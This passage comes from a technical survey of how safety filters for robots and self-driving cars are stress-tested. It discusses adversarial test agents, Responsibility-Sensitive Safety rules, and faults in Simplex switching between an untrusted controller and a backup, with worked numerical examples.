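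In the second set of tests, Givens and colleagues chose starting states by their distance from the unsafe set, without checking whether any controller could keep the system safe from those states. They did not report these results separately for each opponent. Two larger problems, one with three cooperating vehicles and one with a quadrotor, had no adversary.

| Filter | Aircraft, 3 variables | Aircraft, 6 variables | Vehicles, 9 variables | Quadrotor, 13 variables |
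|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| DeepReach | 8.3 ± 4.3% | 11.8 ± 0.8% | 12.6 ± 0.5% | 8.1 ± 0.3% |
| ConDR | 4.7 ± 0.5% | 9.6 ± 1.0% | 4.2 ± 0.3% | 5.2 ± 0.7% |
| MADR | 21.9 ± 1.4% | 13.2 ± 1.7% | 12.2 ± 0.3% | 7.9 ± 0.1% |
| ConDR with MADR | 20.1 ± 1.8% | 13.7 ± 0.7% | 7.3 ± 1.2% | 7.9 ± 0.1% |

ConDR again had the lowest rate in every column, but the absolute numbers are harder to interpret because failure may already have been unavoidable from some starts. With three variables, ConDR's rate was 4.7% here and at most 0.4% from verified starts, so such starts probably account for much of the difference. For the quadrotor, nobody can compute the exact safe set, so the remaining 5.2% could be unavoidable, or the filter could be missing collisions it should prevent.

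Two further experiments show why even a conservative filter needs testing in the closed loop. Without the loss term that stops the network from classifying everything as unsafe, training produced a filter that overrode the nominal controller in every state. The aircraft collided in 34.8% of runs, about twice as often as with no filter, probably because the value function gave poor steering commands. In the other experiment, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the model. ConDR's collision rate stayed steady until the mismatch roughly equalled ε, which was 2% in the standard setting, and then rose. The learned adversary still used the old speeds, so one trained for the new speeds might have caused failures earlier.

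### A fresh adversary for each filter

ConDR's 0.4% collision rate is about eight collisions in 2,000 runs, against an adversary that had no information about ConDR. An adversary trained against the frozen ConDR filter could learn where it reacts late or steers the wrong way. Such an adversary could find many more collisions or none, and the existing tests do not show which. The same is true of the two Go2 filters, whose test adversaries learned from the critic.

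For small systems, testers do not need to train an adversary. The recursion for V_φ has no maximum over commands, so a computer can solve it on a grid for any frozen, memoryless filter. Givens and colleagues had an exact grid solution for the three-variable aircraft problem, and a similar calculation for each filter would give its worst case, up to the grid's accuracy.

In the first of their two studies, Oh and colleagues did this for a pendulum with two state variables. They recorded the command that each of three filters gives at every grid state, computed the best disturbance against that filter, and ran 20 trajectories from near the edge of its safe set. All 60 trajectories stayed safe, including those for a filter whose barrier is not valid under the motor's torque limit. That barrier's safe set extends only about 17° from upright, while failure begins at 60°, so the pendulum can leave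 the set without failing, like the cart with the network h_A.

Larger systems need trained adversaries, and the experiments above suggest how to make their results more informative:

1. Base the reward on the simulated safety margin, not on the filter's critic.
2. Train several adversaries against each frozen filter, with different random seeds and rewards, and give every filter the same simulation budget.
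3. Plant a known fault in a copy of the filter, such as the cart filter that brakes late only between 9.0 and 9.1 m/s. If the adversaries cannot find it, their failure to break the real filter means little.
4. Run every adversary against every filter, and report the highest failure rate for each filter.
5. Record the disturbances in each failing run and replay them in a more accurate simulator, because an adversary may exploit errors in the physics.

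The fourth step matters when testers compare filters. If each filter is tested only against its own adversary, a filter can rank higher because its adversary was poorly trained. If all the filters are tested against one shared adversary, as in the ConDR tests, the ranking may depend on which filters that adversary happens to be good at attacking. Testing every filter against every adversary reduces both problems and adds little computation, since training an adversary usually takes far more simulation than running it.

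## Other road users and opponents as the source of failures

A tester who trains an adversary to push a robot can cap the force. Choosing a limit is harder when the adversary is another driver or a pedestrian, because no filter can protect a car from everything the people around it could physically do. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles. If they close in, it cannot avoid a collision. Any guarantee about traffic must therefore assume something about how others will behave.

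Safety filters differ in how much they assume about other agents. A cautious filter prepares for every action the other agent could take, which leaves it few safe states in a crowd. Other filters predict a single motion, such as walking at constant velocity, and treat any departure from it as a disturbance. Some newer filters infer the other agent's intent and prepare only for actions consistent with it. Assuming a narrower range of behavior lets the robot do more, but a person can more easily act outside that range.

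### The following-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye introduced, has unusually explicit assumptions. Each RSS rule pairs a condition the car can check now with a "proper response", a manoeuvre such as braking to a halt. If the condition holds when the response begins and the other vehicles act responsibly, the car will not collide. Responsible drivers follow five informal principles: they do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

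For a car that follows another in a single lane, the condition is that the gap exceeds

max{ 0, v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B) }.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is its comfortable braking rate, and B is the front car's emergency braking rate. Hasuo quotes example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car covers 6.1 m before it responds and 53.0 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m before it stops, so the required gap is 34.1 m.

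The proof assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates until it responds and the front car brakes as hard as it can. Because b is smaller than B, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so checking those two moments is enough.

Suppose the gap is 35 m and the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly. The rear car makes the proper response but needs 59.1 m to stop, so it crashes at 13.9 m/s. The theorem still holds, because the front car decelerated faster than B allows. Yet if the rear car had braked at 8 m/s², it would have stopped with 2.4 m to spare. The rear car is therefore blameless under the distance rule but not under the fifth principle.

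RSS fits the Simplex architecture well. The decision module checks the RSS condition, and the backup carries out the proper response, so the proof does not depend on how complicated the nominal controller is. But engineers must write and prove a separate rule for each kind of traffic situation. Where no rule applies, the nominal controller drives without a guarantee.

### Rewarding collisions that the tested car caused

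An adversary rewarded for any collision often finds collisions that are not the tested car's fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. Its original reward was the usual one for adaptive stress testing, described earlier.

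In most of the collisions that this adversary caused, the car had followed the RSS rules throughout. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. Corso and colleagues then changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a set share of the run. Every collision found with the new reward involved improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it. (For runs without a collision, the published formula gives the adversary less reward the more improperly the car drives. This contradicts the stated aim, so the formula probably contains a sign error.)

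In a separate change meant to reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues rewarded the search for finding failures that differed from those it had already found. Their scenario had two cars and two pedestrians.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car comes too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

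Pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures, so making the failures more varied does not by itself determine who is at fault. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards for future work.

Testers can also search for any collision and sort the results afterwards. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, wrote the RSS rules as an STL formula and applied it to a simulated car on a three-lane highway with two other cars. They compared it with a plain minimum-distance requirement.

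| How they chose the tests | Number of tests | Broke the distance requirement | Broke the RSS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 59.4% | 22.9% |
| Search for distance violations | 1,000 | 98.0% | 59.4% |
| Search for RSS violations | 350 | 85.7% | 16.6% |

Of the random tests, 384 broke only the distance requirement, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues discarded them as uninformative about the tested car. Another 19 broke only the RSS rules, which revealed dangerous driving that happened not to end in a near miss. Surprisingly, a direct search for RSS violations (last row) found proportionally fewer of them than random sampling did. The RSS formula combines distances, speeds and accelerations, so the scale problem described earlier may have misdirected the search.

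The counts also depend on questionable parameters, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues say they chose for demonstration. They list 2.5 m/s² as the hardest braking allowed and 4 m/s² as the braking required of the tested car. With these values, the distance formula requires no gap between two cars travelling at 20 m/s. But if the front car brakes at 2.5 m/s² and the rear car accelerates until it responds, the rear car needs a gap of about 5 m, because the cars are closest while both are still moving. Hasuo's proof excludes this case by requiring the rear car's required braking to be weaker than the hardest braking allowed. The share of collisions that the RSS formula excused is therefore probably too high.

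### Driving agents that attack cruise control

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, restrict the attacker instead. It drives in front of several simulated cars and succeeds only if two of them come too close to each other while it keeps a safe distance itself, so it cannot win by ramming anyone. The other cars use adaptive cruise control and MOBIL, a standard set of lane-changing rules.

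The attacker learned to choose its steering and acceleration from laser-scanner readings, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic. The baseline was cross-entropy search over a fixed template of attacker behaviour. In the table, discrepancy and dispersion measure how unevenly the failures cover the range of possible failures, so lower values are better.

| Scenario | Method | Failures in 1,000 runs | Time per run | Discrepancy | Dispersion |
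|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 s | 0.111 | 0.954 |
| Single-lane platoon | Trained attacker | 104 | 7.3 s | 0.094 | 0.903 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 s | 0.092 | 0.852 |
| Multi-lane highway | Trained attacker | 155 | 7.2 s | 0.147 | 0.830 |

The trained attacker found more failures per run than cross-entropy search on the multi-lane highway, but its runs took over three times as long. Per hour of simulation, cross-entropy search found about 193 failures there and the trained attacker about 77. In the platoon, the figures were 528 and 51. The trained attacker's failures were more varied in the platoon, but the two measures of variety give conflicting results for the highway.

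The trained attacker's clearest advantage was severity on the highway, where it scored 0.40 on a measure that combines closeness, braking and impact speed, compared with 0.23 for cross-entropy search. Chang and colleagues also conclude that its attacks were more realistic, but the evidence is weak because the differences from ordinary driving varied so much between runs. The tested cars had no safety filter. The study shows that a trained attacker can cause collisions without putting itself at risk, but a simpler search may still be the better use of computing time.

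### Filters that infer intentions

If a filter infers other people's intentions, an opponent can attack that inference too. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The car has to infer which of nine goals the person is heading for, and whether the person is a pedestrian (up to 2 m/s) or a Segway rider (up to 8 m/s). It assigns each hypothesis a probability and updates it as the person moves. A belief-space filter adds these probabilities to the state x and computes a safety value for the enlarged state. When a hypothesis becomes unlikely enough, the filter stops preparing for the actions that go with it.

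The guarantee requires an exact value function. It also requires what Hu calls the Inference Hypothesis, that the person's actual movement is always among those the filter still accounts for. If the car rules out the Segway too early and the person speeds up to 8 m/s, the guarantee no longer applies.

Hu ran 1,000 trials against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning. The opponent learned to move ambiguously, so the car assigned nearly equal probabilities to its possible intentions and took longer to infer the true one. The belief-space filter still kept the car safe in 94.3% of trials, compared with 77.7% for a filter that ignored intentions and prepared for every action. In theory, the more cautious filter should be at least as safe from any state where safety is possible, so its lower rate probably comes from errors in the learned network or from starting states where it could not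 guarantee safety.

Further tests separated the two sources of failure. Hu simulated 20,000 runs from states that the filter considered safe, and 438 of them failed. The inference was wrong at some point in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) failed. When the inference was right, about 0.5% of runs failed. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold, and tested only starting states that passed. This reduced the failures to 107 in 20,000, and the inference was wrong in 101 of them.

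Conformal prediction on these runs certifies a safety rate of 99.2%, up from 97.3% without the classifier. Hu notes that the figure applies only to the fixed opponent in the test. Hu expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures than this one, which is plausible but not part of the guarantee. A new opponent could learn to look predictable at first and become deceptive later, which the classifier might not anticipate.

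### A budget for surprises

*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) limits the total effort of a disturbance instead of its size at each moment. Its value J(x) is the smallest total effort that causes a failure from state x when the robot follows a fixed backup policy.

If the cart is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with full braking as the backup, the least-effort attack that causes a crash is a sharp shove at the start that adds 0.95 m/s. Effort here is the size of a push times its duration, so J is 0.95. A push of 9 m/s² for a tenth of a second has an effort of 0.9 and so cannot cause a crash. A steady push of 1 m/s² does cause one, but it exceeds the budget of 0.95 in less than a second. By contrast, a filter designed for pushes of at most 1 m/s² accounts for the steady push but offers no guarantee against the shove.

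So and colleagues prove that if J is at least D at the start, a filter can keep the robot safe against any disturbance whose total effort is below D. The filter hands over to the backup whenever J falls to D. The proof needs the limit on effort to hold only from the last handover until the failure, so small disturbances before that handover do not count toward it, even if they last an hour. The theorem covers the exact J, not the neural network that approximates it.

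In a hardware test, a Go2 robot walked between waypoints while a small drone flew nearby. The filters modelled the drone as keeping a constant speed and direction, but it turned towards the robot at random. In one run, the drone turned into the robot's path. The robot collided with it when using a filter whose value function did not account for disturbances, but avoided it when using the LEAP filter. This comparison favours LEAP, because the other filter was not designed to handle such turns. A filter trained against disturbances of limited size is a stronger baseline, and it had the second-highest safety rate, after LEAP.

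The advantage of a budget is clearer in a simulated crowd. So and colleagues found that the rival filter was not safe enough when trained with a small limit on disturbances and made too little progress when trained with a large one. LEAP did not need such a limit during training, although the designer still had to choose D.

### Human opponents

People can invent attacks that no simulated opponent has tried. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had a person play a touchdown game against a Go2 robot. The attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out, and the defender tries to stop them. The robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or initiates a collision. The player closing in faster counts as the one who initiated the collision.

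The S2C method first trains a filter against a simulated adversary and then trains the game policy with the filter switched on. The other four policies learned to balance safety and winning without a filter. Each policy played ten rounds in each role.

| Policy | Safe when attacking | Safe when defending | Scored as attacker | Held out as defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C, with filter | 80% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
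| Training rounds end at a violation | 60% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Penalty in the reward | 30% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10% |

The perfect safety rate in the fourth row is misleading, because that robot crossed the field passively and never stopped the attacker. With only ten rounds, S2C's 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The opponent also played harder against S2C, reaching an average peak speed of 2.1 m/s when the robot attacked, compared with 0.7 m/s against the policy in the last row, which if anything favours the weaker policies.

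The hardware test cannot separate the filter's effect from that of the training, but the simulated game can. Wu and colleagues added the same filter to the other four policies, which then stayed safe in 69% to 77% of simulated games, compared with 88% for S2C. The filter made almost no difference for the policy in the second row. A perfect filter would keep any policy safe, so these results suggest that the learned filter has gaps that S2C's policy had learned to avoid. A tester should therefore pair a filter with unfamiliar nominal controllers as well as unfamiliar opponents. Wu and colleagues prove that no opponent restricted to safe play can exploit a policy pair in equilibrium, but the proof assumes perfect filters, and the human opponent was not restricted to safe play.

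*VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) tested a learned barrier on a wheeled robot whose nominal controller did not account for safety. The barrier describes the robot's motion relative to an obstacle, as in the same team's earlier method, *CN-CBF* (2026). In ten trials, one or two pedestrians deliberately walked into the robot's path, and it never hit them. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The pedestrians presumably wanted to avoid a collision, so they may have slowed down or stepped aside where a simulated adversary would have kept going.

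In a representative run, the barrier's value became slightly negative as the pedestrians passed. Derajić and colleagues attribute this to differences between the model and the robot, such as wheel slip and late, noisy detections. The filter's optimiser could still find a solution because it may violate the constraint in exchange for a penalty. During training, they had treated the robot and the pedestrians as a few centimetres larger than they were, so a small negative value did not mean contact. The run therefore contradicted the claim of forward invariance without violating the safety requirement, and a tester who recorded only collisions would have missed this.

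### How much freedom an adversary should have

Critics of unrestricted adversaries argue that collision counts from such tests are weak evidence about the tested system. In the crosswalk scenario with two cars, the original search found 25 failures, and a pedestrian was responsible for all of them. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes avoidability part of the search. It counts a collision only if a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from UN Regulation 157, would have avoided it in the same situation.

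Xiao and colleagues trained their adversary to cause collisions that their main driver model would have avoided. In city traffic, that model would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions the adversary caused, compared with 79.7% for a Japanese driver model and 97.1% for one based on RSS. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and 2.2% were unavoidable for all three. With the best rival method, the main model would have avoided about half as large a share, but the rival methods were designed only to cause collisions, whether or not they were avoidable.

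Whether a collision counts as avoidable thus depends on the reference driver. On roundabouts, the main model would have avoided only 57.5% of collisions, probably because it can brake but not steer. *ScenePilot* (2026) shows more generally that braking and steering together can sometimes prevent a collision that braking alone cannot. A check based on a driver that only brakes may therefore classify a collision as unavoidable when the filter could have prevented it by steering. The invariant sets of Chou and colleagues do not depend on a reference driver, but they are computable only for small systems.

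Tight restrictions on an adversary may exclude the behaviour that matters. One such restriction keeps the adversary plausible by making it imitate recorded drivers. This is attractive because, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, simple driving rules such as MOBIL reproduce overall traffic patterns but not the full variety of individual drivers, whereas models trained on recordings can copy more of it. But recordings contain few emergencies, and people may act differently around robots. If pedestrians learn that a robot always gives way, some will step in front of it on purpose, as in the trials by Derajić and colleagues, and data from ordinary traffic would make this look implausible.

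The earlier crash, in which the front car hits a lorry and stops dead 35 m ahead, shows how much the choice of restriction matters.

| Restriction on the search | Would the crash count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | No | It stops harder than that |
| Limit on total effort | Only if the limit is at least 20 m/s | The front car loses 20 m/s of speed |
| Penalty for unlikely actions | Only if the search finds no likelier crash | Such stops are rare |
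| Attacker must stay safe itself | No | The front car crashes |
| Tested car must break the RSS distance rule | No | It kept its distance and braked as required |
| Some braking within 8 m/s² must avoid the crash | Yes | Full braking stops the car 2.4 m short |

Each restriction suits a different purpose. To refute a certificate, a tester needs exactly the behaviour the certificate allows, whether or not anyone drives that way. Estimating risk in traffic requires realistic probabilities. Engineers who want to improve a filter need avoidable crashes, including unlikely ones like this pile-up.

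A tester with several of these aims can search broadly and sort the failures afterwards, which worked better than searching directly for RSS violations in tests by Hekmatnejad and colleagues. The search must also reward variety, or every failure may be of the same kind, as in the crosswalk test, where sorting would have left no failures. Testers can also report the smallest violation that causes a crash, as with the pushes on the cart. For example, with a gap of 35 m, the rear car's proper response fails only if the front car brakes harder than about 8.3 m/s².

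## Tests of the switch between an untrusted controller and a backup

The safety guarantee of the Simplex architecture depends on the backup's recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The guarantee has three parts:

- The backup keeps the system safe from every state in the recoverable set.
- The decision module switches to the backup before the system leaves that set.
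- The module returns control only if it could still switch back in time.

If all three hold, the system stays safe whatever the nominal controller does.

### The switching condition

Suppose the module makes a decision every T seconds, and a command that it passes stays in force until the next decision. The cart's backup is full braking, so its recoverable set is d ≥ v²/10. Under a command u, the cart's speed after T seconds is v + uT and its gap has shrunk by vT + uT²/2. The module may therefore pass u only if

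d ≥ vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/10.

If the nominal controller can change its command between decisions, the module has to assume full acceleration. With u = 5, the condition becomes

d ≥ v²/10 + 2vT + 5T².

At 10 m/s, this gives the following gaps:

| Decision period | Gap needed to hold speed | Gap needed to accelerate fully |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 10.5 m | 11.01 m |
| 0.1 s | 11 m | 12.05 m |
| 0.2 s | 12 m | 14.2 m |
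| 0.5 s | 15 m | 21.25 m |

### Faults and the inputs that expose them

A module switches late if it underestimates what the nominal controller can do in one period. Suppose T is 0.1 s and the module assumes that the cart will hold its speed. A nominal controller that holds speed never causes a crash, but if it accelerates fully when the cart is 11 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the cart reaches 10.5 m/s with less than 10 m left and hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. If the nominal controller always accelerates, about half of all starting gaps lead to a crash. From the others, the module happens to switch while the cart can still stop.

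An overestimated recoverable set may cause crashes only at high speed. With the faulty barrier d − v²/12 and a margin of 0.5 m, the error exceeds the margin only above 5.5 m/s. Tests with a nominal controller that cruises at 5 m/s would miss these crashes, so the search has to include controllers that accelerate past 5.5 m/s.

The backup can also fail because of a factor that the recoverable set leaves out, such as brake temperature. Suppose the cart's brakes decelerate it at 5 m/s² when cold but only 4 m/s² when hot. A nominal controller can heat them by repeatedly accelerating and braking far from the wall, then approach at 10 m/s. The backup takes over 10 m from the wall, but with hot brakes the cart needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. Tests that always start near the wall with cold brakes would miss this failure.

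Faults in returning control depend on the release rule. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched modules, which return control as soon as the danger condition clears, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. Unlatched modules are prone to chattering, or rapid switching between controllers. Suppose the cart's backup accelerates away from the wall and the nominal controller always accelerates towards it. With a period of 0.1 s, the cart can shuttle over the last 5 cm before the wall, with control switching five times a second. The cart never touches the wall, but the constant reversals wear out the motor.

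A latched module can directly cause a crash if it returns control on a timer. For example, suppose the backup starts braking when the cart is 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. The timer returns control after one second, when the cart is 2.5 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. If the nominal controller then accelerates for a single period, the cart hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. Finding this fault requires searching over sequences of commands, because the module's response depends on the timer as well as the cart's state. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) uses a safer release rule, which returns control only when the RSS condition holds with a margin.

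Finally, the module may miss a deadline. If it passes full acceleration at 12.05 m and 10 m/s and then misses the next decision, the cart hits the wall at 4.6 m/s. If 1% of decisions are late and only one decision per approach matters, random tests need 100 approaches on average to produce a crash. A search can find the crash faster by choosing which decision is late, or by adding obstacles that slow the calculation at the critical moment.

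### The nominal controller as an adversary

The guarantee is meant to hold for any nominal controller, so engineers can change the controller without repeating the safety verification, which Hobbs and colleagues count as an advantage. Tests with one well-behaved controller cannot support a guarantee for every controller. In the simulated touchdown game of Wu and colleagues, for example, the same learned filter protected some policies better than others.

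An adversary that chooses the nominal commands is also easier to justify than one that chooses disturbances, because the guarantee covers every command the actuators can carry out, whereas disturbances need an agreed limit. If the other assumptions hold, any crash the chosen commands cause refutes the guarantee.

Hobbs and colleagues use a simple version in their demonstration, where the nominal controller always demands full acceleration towards an obstacle. This is not always the most dangerous choice. Suppose a module predicts the effect of the nominal command for one second, and switches to full braking if the cart would hit the wall within that time. It checks so often that the decision period is negligible. Three nominal controllers approach the wall, each reaching 9 m/s before the module intervenes:

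| Nominal controller | Gap and speed when the backup takes over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates fully | 11.5 m, 9 m/s | Stops 3.4 m from the wall |
| Holds its speed | 9 m, 9 m/s | Stops 0.9 m from the wall |
| From 9 m, brakes as gently as the module allows | 5.2 m, 7.7 m/s | Hits the wall at 2.7 m/s |

The third controller brakes at 2(v − d), which is just enough to avoid hitting the wall for one more second. By the time 2(v − d) reaches full braking, the cart can no longer stop before the wall. A tester who used only full acceleration would have concluded that the module had plenty of margin.

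To estimate how often the system will fail in use, testers need the controller they intend to deploy, because crashes caused by an unrealistic controller are weak evidence of that rate. But a good controller may rarely trigger the switch to the backup. Jäger and colleagues used a neural network that imitates human driving to drive a robot along an urban test track. Apart from the start and end of the track, the backup intervened only three times in three runs.

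The four studies discussed below ran chosen scenarios or injected chosen faults, and none searched for the worst case. The F-16 ground collision benchmark involves a search on a switching safety system, but not over the commands of an untrusted controller.

### Black-Box Simplex

Proving that a backup works can be the hardest part of a Simplex design. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. In each period, the nominal controller proposes a command and an unproven backup adds a plan for what to do afterwards. The decision module simulates the result and accepts the plan only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever. Otherwise the module continues with the last plan it accepted.

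If the cart is 11 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the plan might be to hold speed for 0.1 s, brake fully for two seconds and then stand still. The cart would stop right at the wall, so the module accepts the plan. If the nominal controller's next command is to accelerate, the new plan fails the check, and the module carries out the braking from the stored plan.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. This holds even if the backup is wrong. The module can also abandon a check that takes too long, because it still has the stored plan. Safety then depends on the module's check and its model of the system.

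In one case study, 12 simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and every robot arrived. The smallest separation was 1.724, just above the required 1.7. This was a single run from one starting arrangement, though Mehmood and colleagues call it a stress test.

The other case study applied the same idea to groups of F-16s. The nominal controller sent every aircraft through the centre of the circle. The backup used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues adapted it from pairs of aircraft to larger groups. The module required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 ft apart.

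| Aircraft | Smallest separation, neural networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The architecture kept the simulated F-16s apart even though both controllers were unsafe. With four aircraft, it also interfered less than the neural networks alone, which kept the aircraft much further apart than necessary. But the module apparently predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them, so these runs could not expose errors in the model. With 15 aircraft, the minimum separation exceeded the required 1,500 ft by only half a foot, so a small model error could have broken that requirement, though not the 500 ft limit that defines a near mid-air collision.

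Tests could also target computing time. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so on a single processor core it would run less than four times faster than real time for 15. The module could then check only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. The stored plan should cover a missed deadline, but the case studies do not test this.

The robots' module also has a gap in its check. It treats a plan as permanently safe if the robots' final straight paths do not cross, but robots count as colliding when they come within 1.7 of each other, which can happen without their paths crossing. For example, a fast robot can overtake a slow one on a parallel path at a distance of 1. The backup steers the robots outwards, so they may never reach such a state, but the theorem requires the module to reject every unsafe plan. A search could find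 this error by testing the module alone, without simulating the whole system. The F-16 module instead requires the distances between all aircraft to be growing, which is enough if they fly straight from then on.

### Real-time reachability on small racing cars

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, studied a decision module for one-tenth-scale racing cars. Every 0.05 s, the module computes boxes that contain every position the car could reach in the next second if its command stays constant. It switches to the backup if a box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. The untrusted controller regains control after proposing safe commands for 30 periods in a row (1.5 s).

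The backup steers towards the largest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if an obstacle is within 0.5 m. It has no safety proof, so the first part of the Simplex guarantee is missing. Musau and colleagues considered the car's stopping time when they chose the one-second horizon. The cart at 9 m/s needs 1.8 s to stop, so a one-second prediction failed for it.

Simulations compared three nominal controllers in 12 settings with different speeds, numbers of cars and obstacles. Each controller had five one-minute runs per setting, or 60 runs in total.

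| Nominal controller | Runs with a collision, no switch | Runs with a collision, with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 | 10 |
| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 | 12 |

The switch reduced the number of runs with a collision from 81 to 22 of 180, but the gap-following controller did worse with it. All ten of that controller's collisions occurred with two cars and a target speed of 0.5 m/s, where it had never collided on its own. Musau and colleagues do not explain this. The slow backup may have blocked the other car, which drove at 0.5 m/s. However, the backup was also in charge most of the time at higher target speeds, and the controller had no collisions there. The share of commands that the module judged safe barely varied between the ten runs, so they may be two crashes repeated five times each. A search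 that varied the starting positions would give more information than such repetitions.

The other results also seem to depend on details of the scenario. All 22 collisions in tests with the switch occurred in settings with two cars rather than three, although more traffic should make driving harder.

In further tests, Musau and colleagues eliminated the collisions by predicting much further ahead, but the backup then drove far more of the time. Even with the one-second horizon, the module classified only 13% to 17% of the gap-following controller's commands as safe at 1.5 m/s. Testers should therefore report how often the backup was in control, because a module that never lets the untrusted controller drive can have a perfect safety record without its switching being tested.

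The calculation had to finish within 25 ms in each period. The car's own computer missed at most 0.03% of these deadlines on average. The laptop that ran the simulations missed up to 2.8%, or about 34 a minute. The study does not examine whether any late decision contributed to a collision.

### Designs from 2026

Jäger and colleagues let the decision module choose between two backups for a robot that must stay within 1 m of a path. One backup drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. They tested the switch by reversing the nominal controller's steering.

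In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations of motion as the proof, looking one period ahead was enough, and the largest deviation was 0.98 m. Later tests used a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the real robot. The realistic simulation in the table covers one circular path and each backup alone, while the robot tests cover three circular paths and also combine the two backups.

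| How far ahead the module looks | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, robot | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 |

The matched simulation supports the switching logic, but the proof's model leaves out wheel slip and actuator delays. On the robot, these probably had the same effect as a late switch. Looking further ahead compensated for them, but Jäger and colleagues found the right distance by trial and error, so the proof does not cover it. The slowest of 81,749 decisions took 4.1 ms of a 50 ms period, so computing time was not the problem.

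All three violations at 0.5 s occurred when the module could use both backups, and none occurred in the 86 interventions when it had only one. Jäger and colleagues trace the violations to switches directly to the faster backup during a recovery. If all the set-ups were equally risky, chance would produce this split about 4% of the time. The evidence is therefore suggestive, and it is a good reason to search for dangerous switches between backups as well as dangerous nominal commands.

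The search can also vary the path. The module selects a recoverable set based on the path's estimated curvature, which Jäger and colleagues acknowledge can be too low where the curvature changes sharply. An adversary could place such a bend where the robot is already close to its limit.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the untrusted side another way to cause a failure, because the car's safety layer takes lane boundaries from the learned driving system it supervises. The safety layer uses these boundaries to avoid braking unnecessarily for obstacles in other lanes. It has its own obstacle detector, which uses laser scans and provably detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and it brakes if the learned system misses one.

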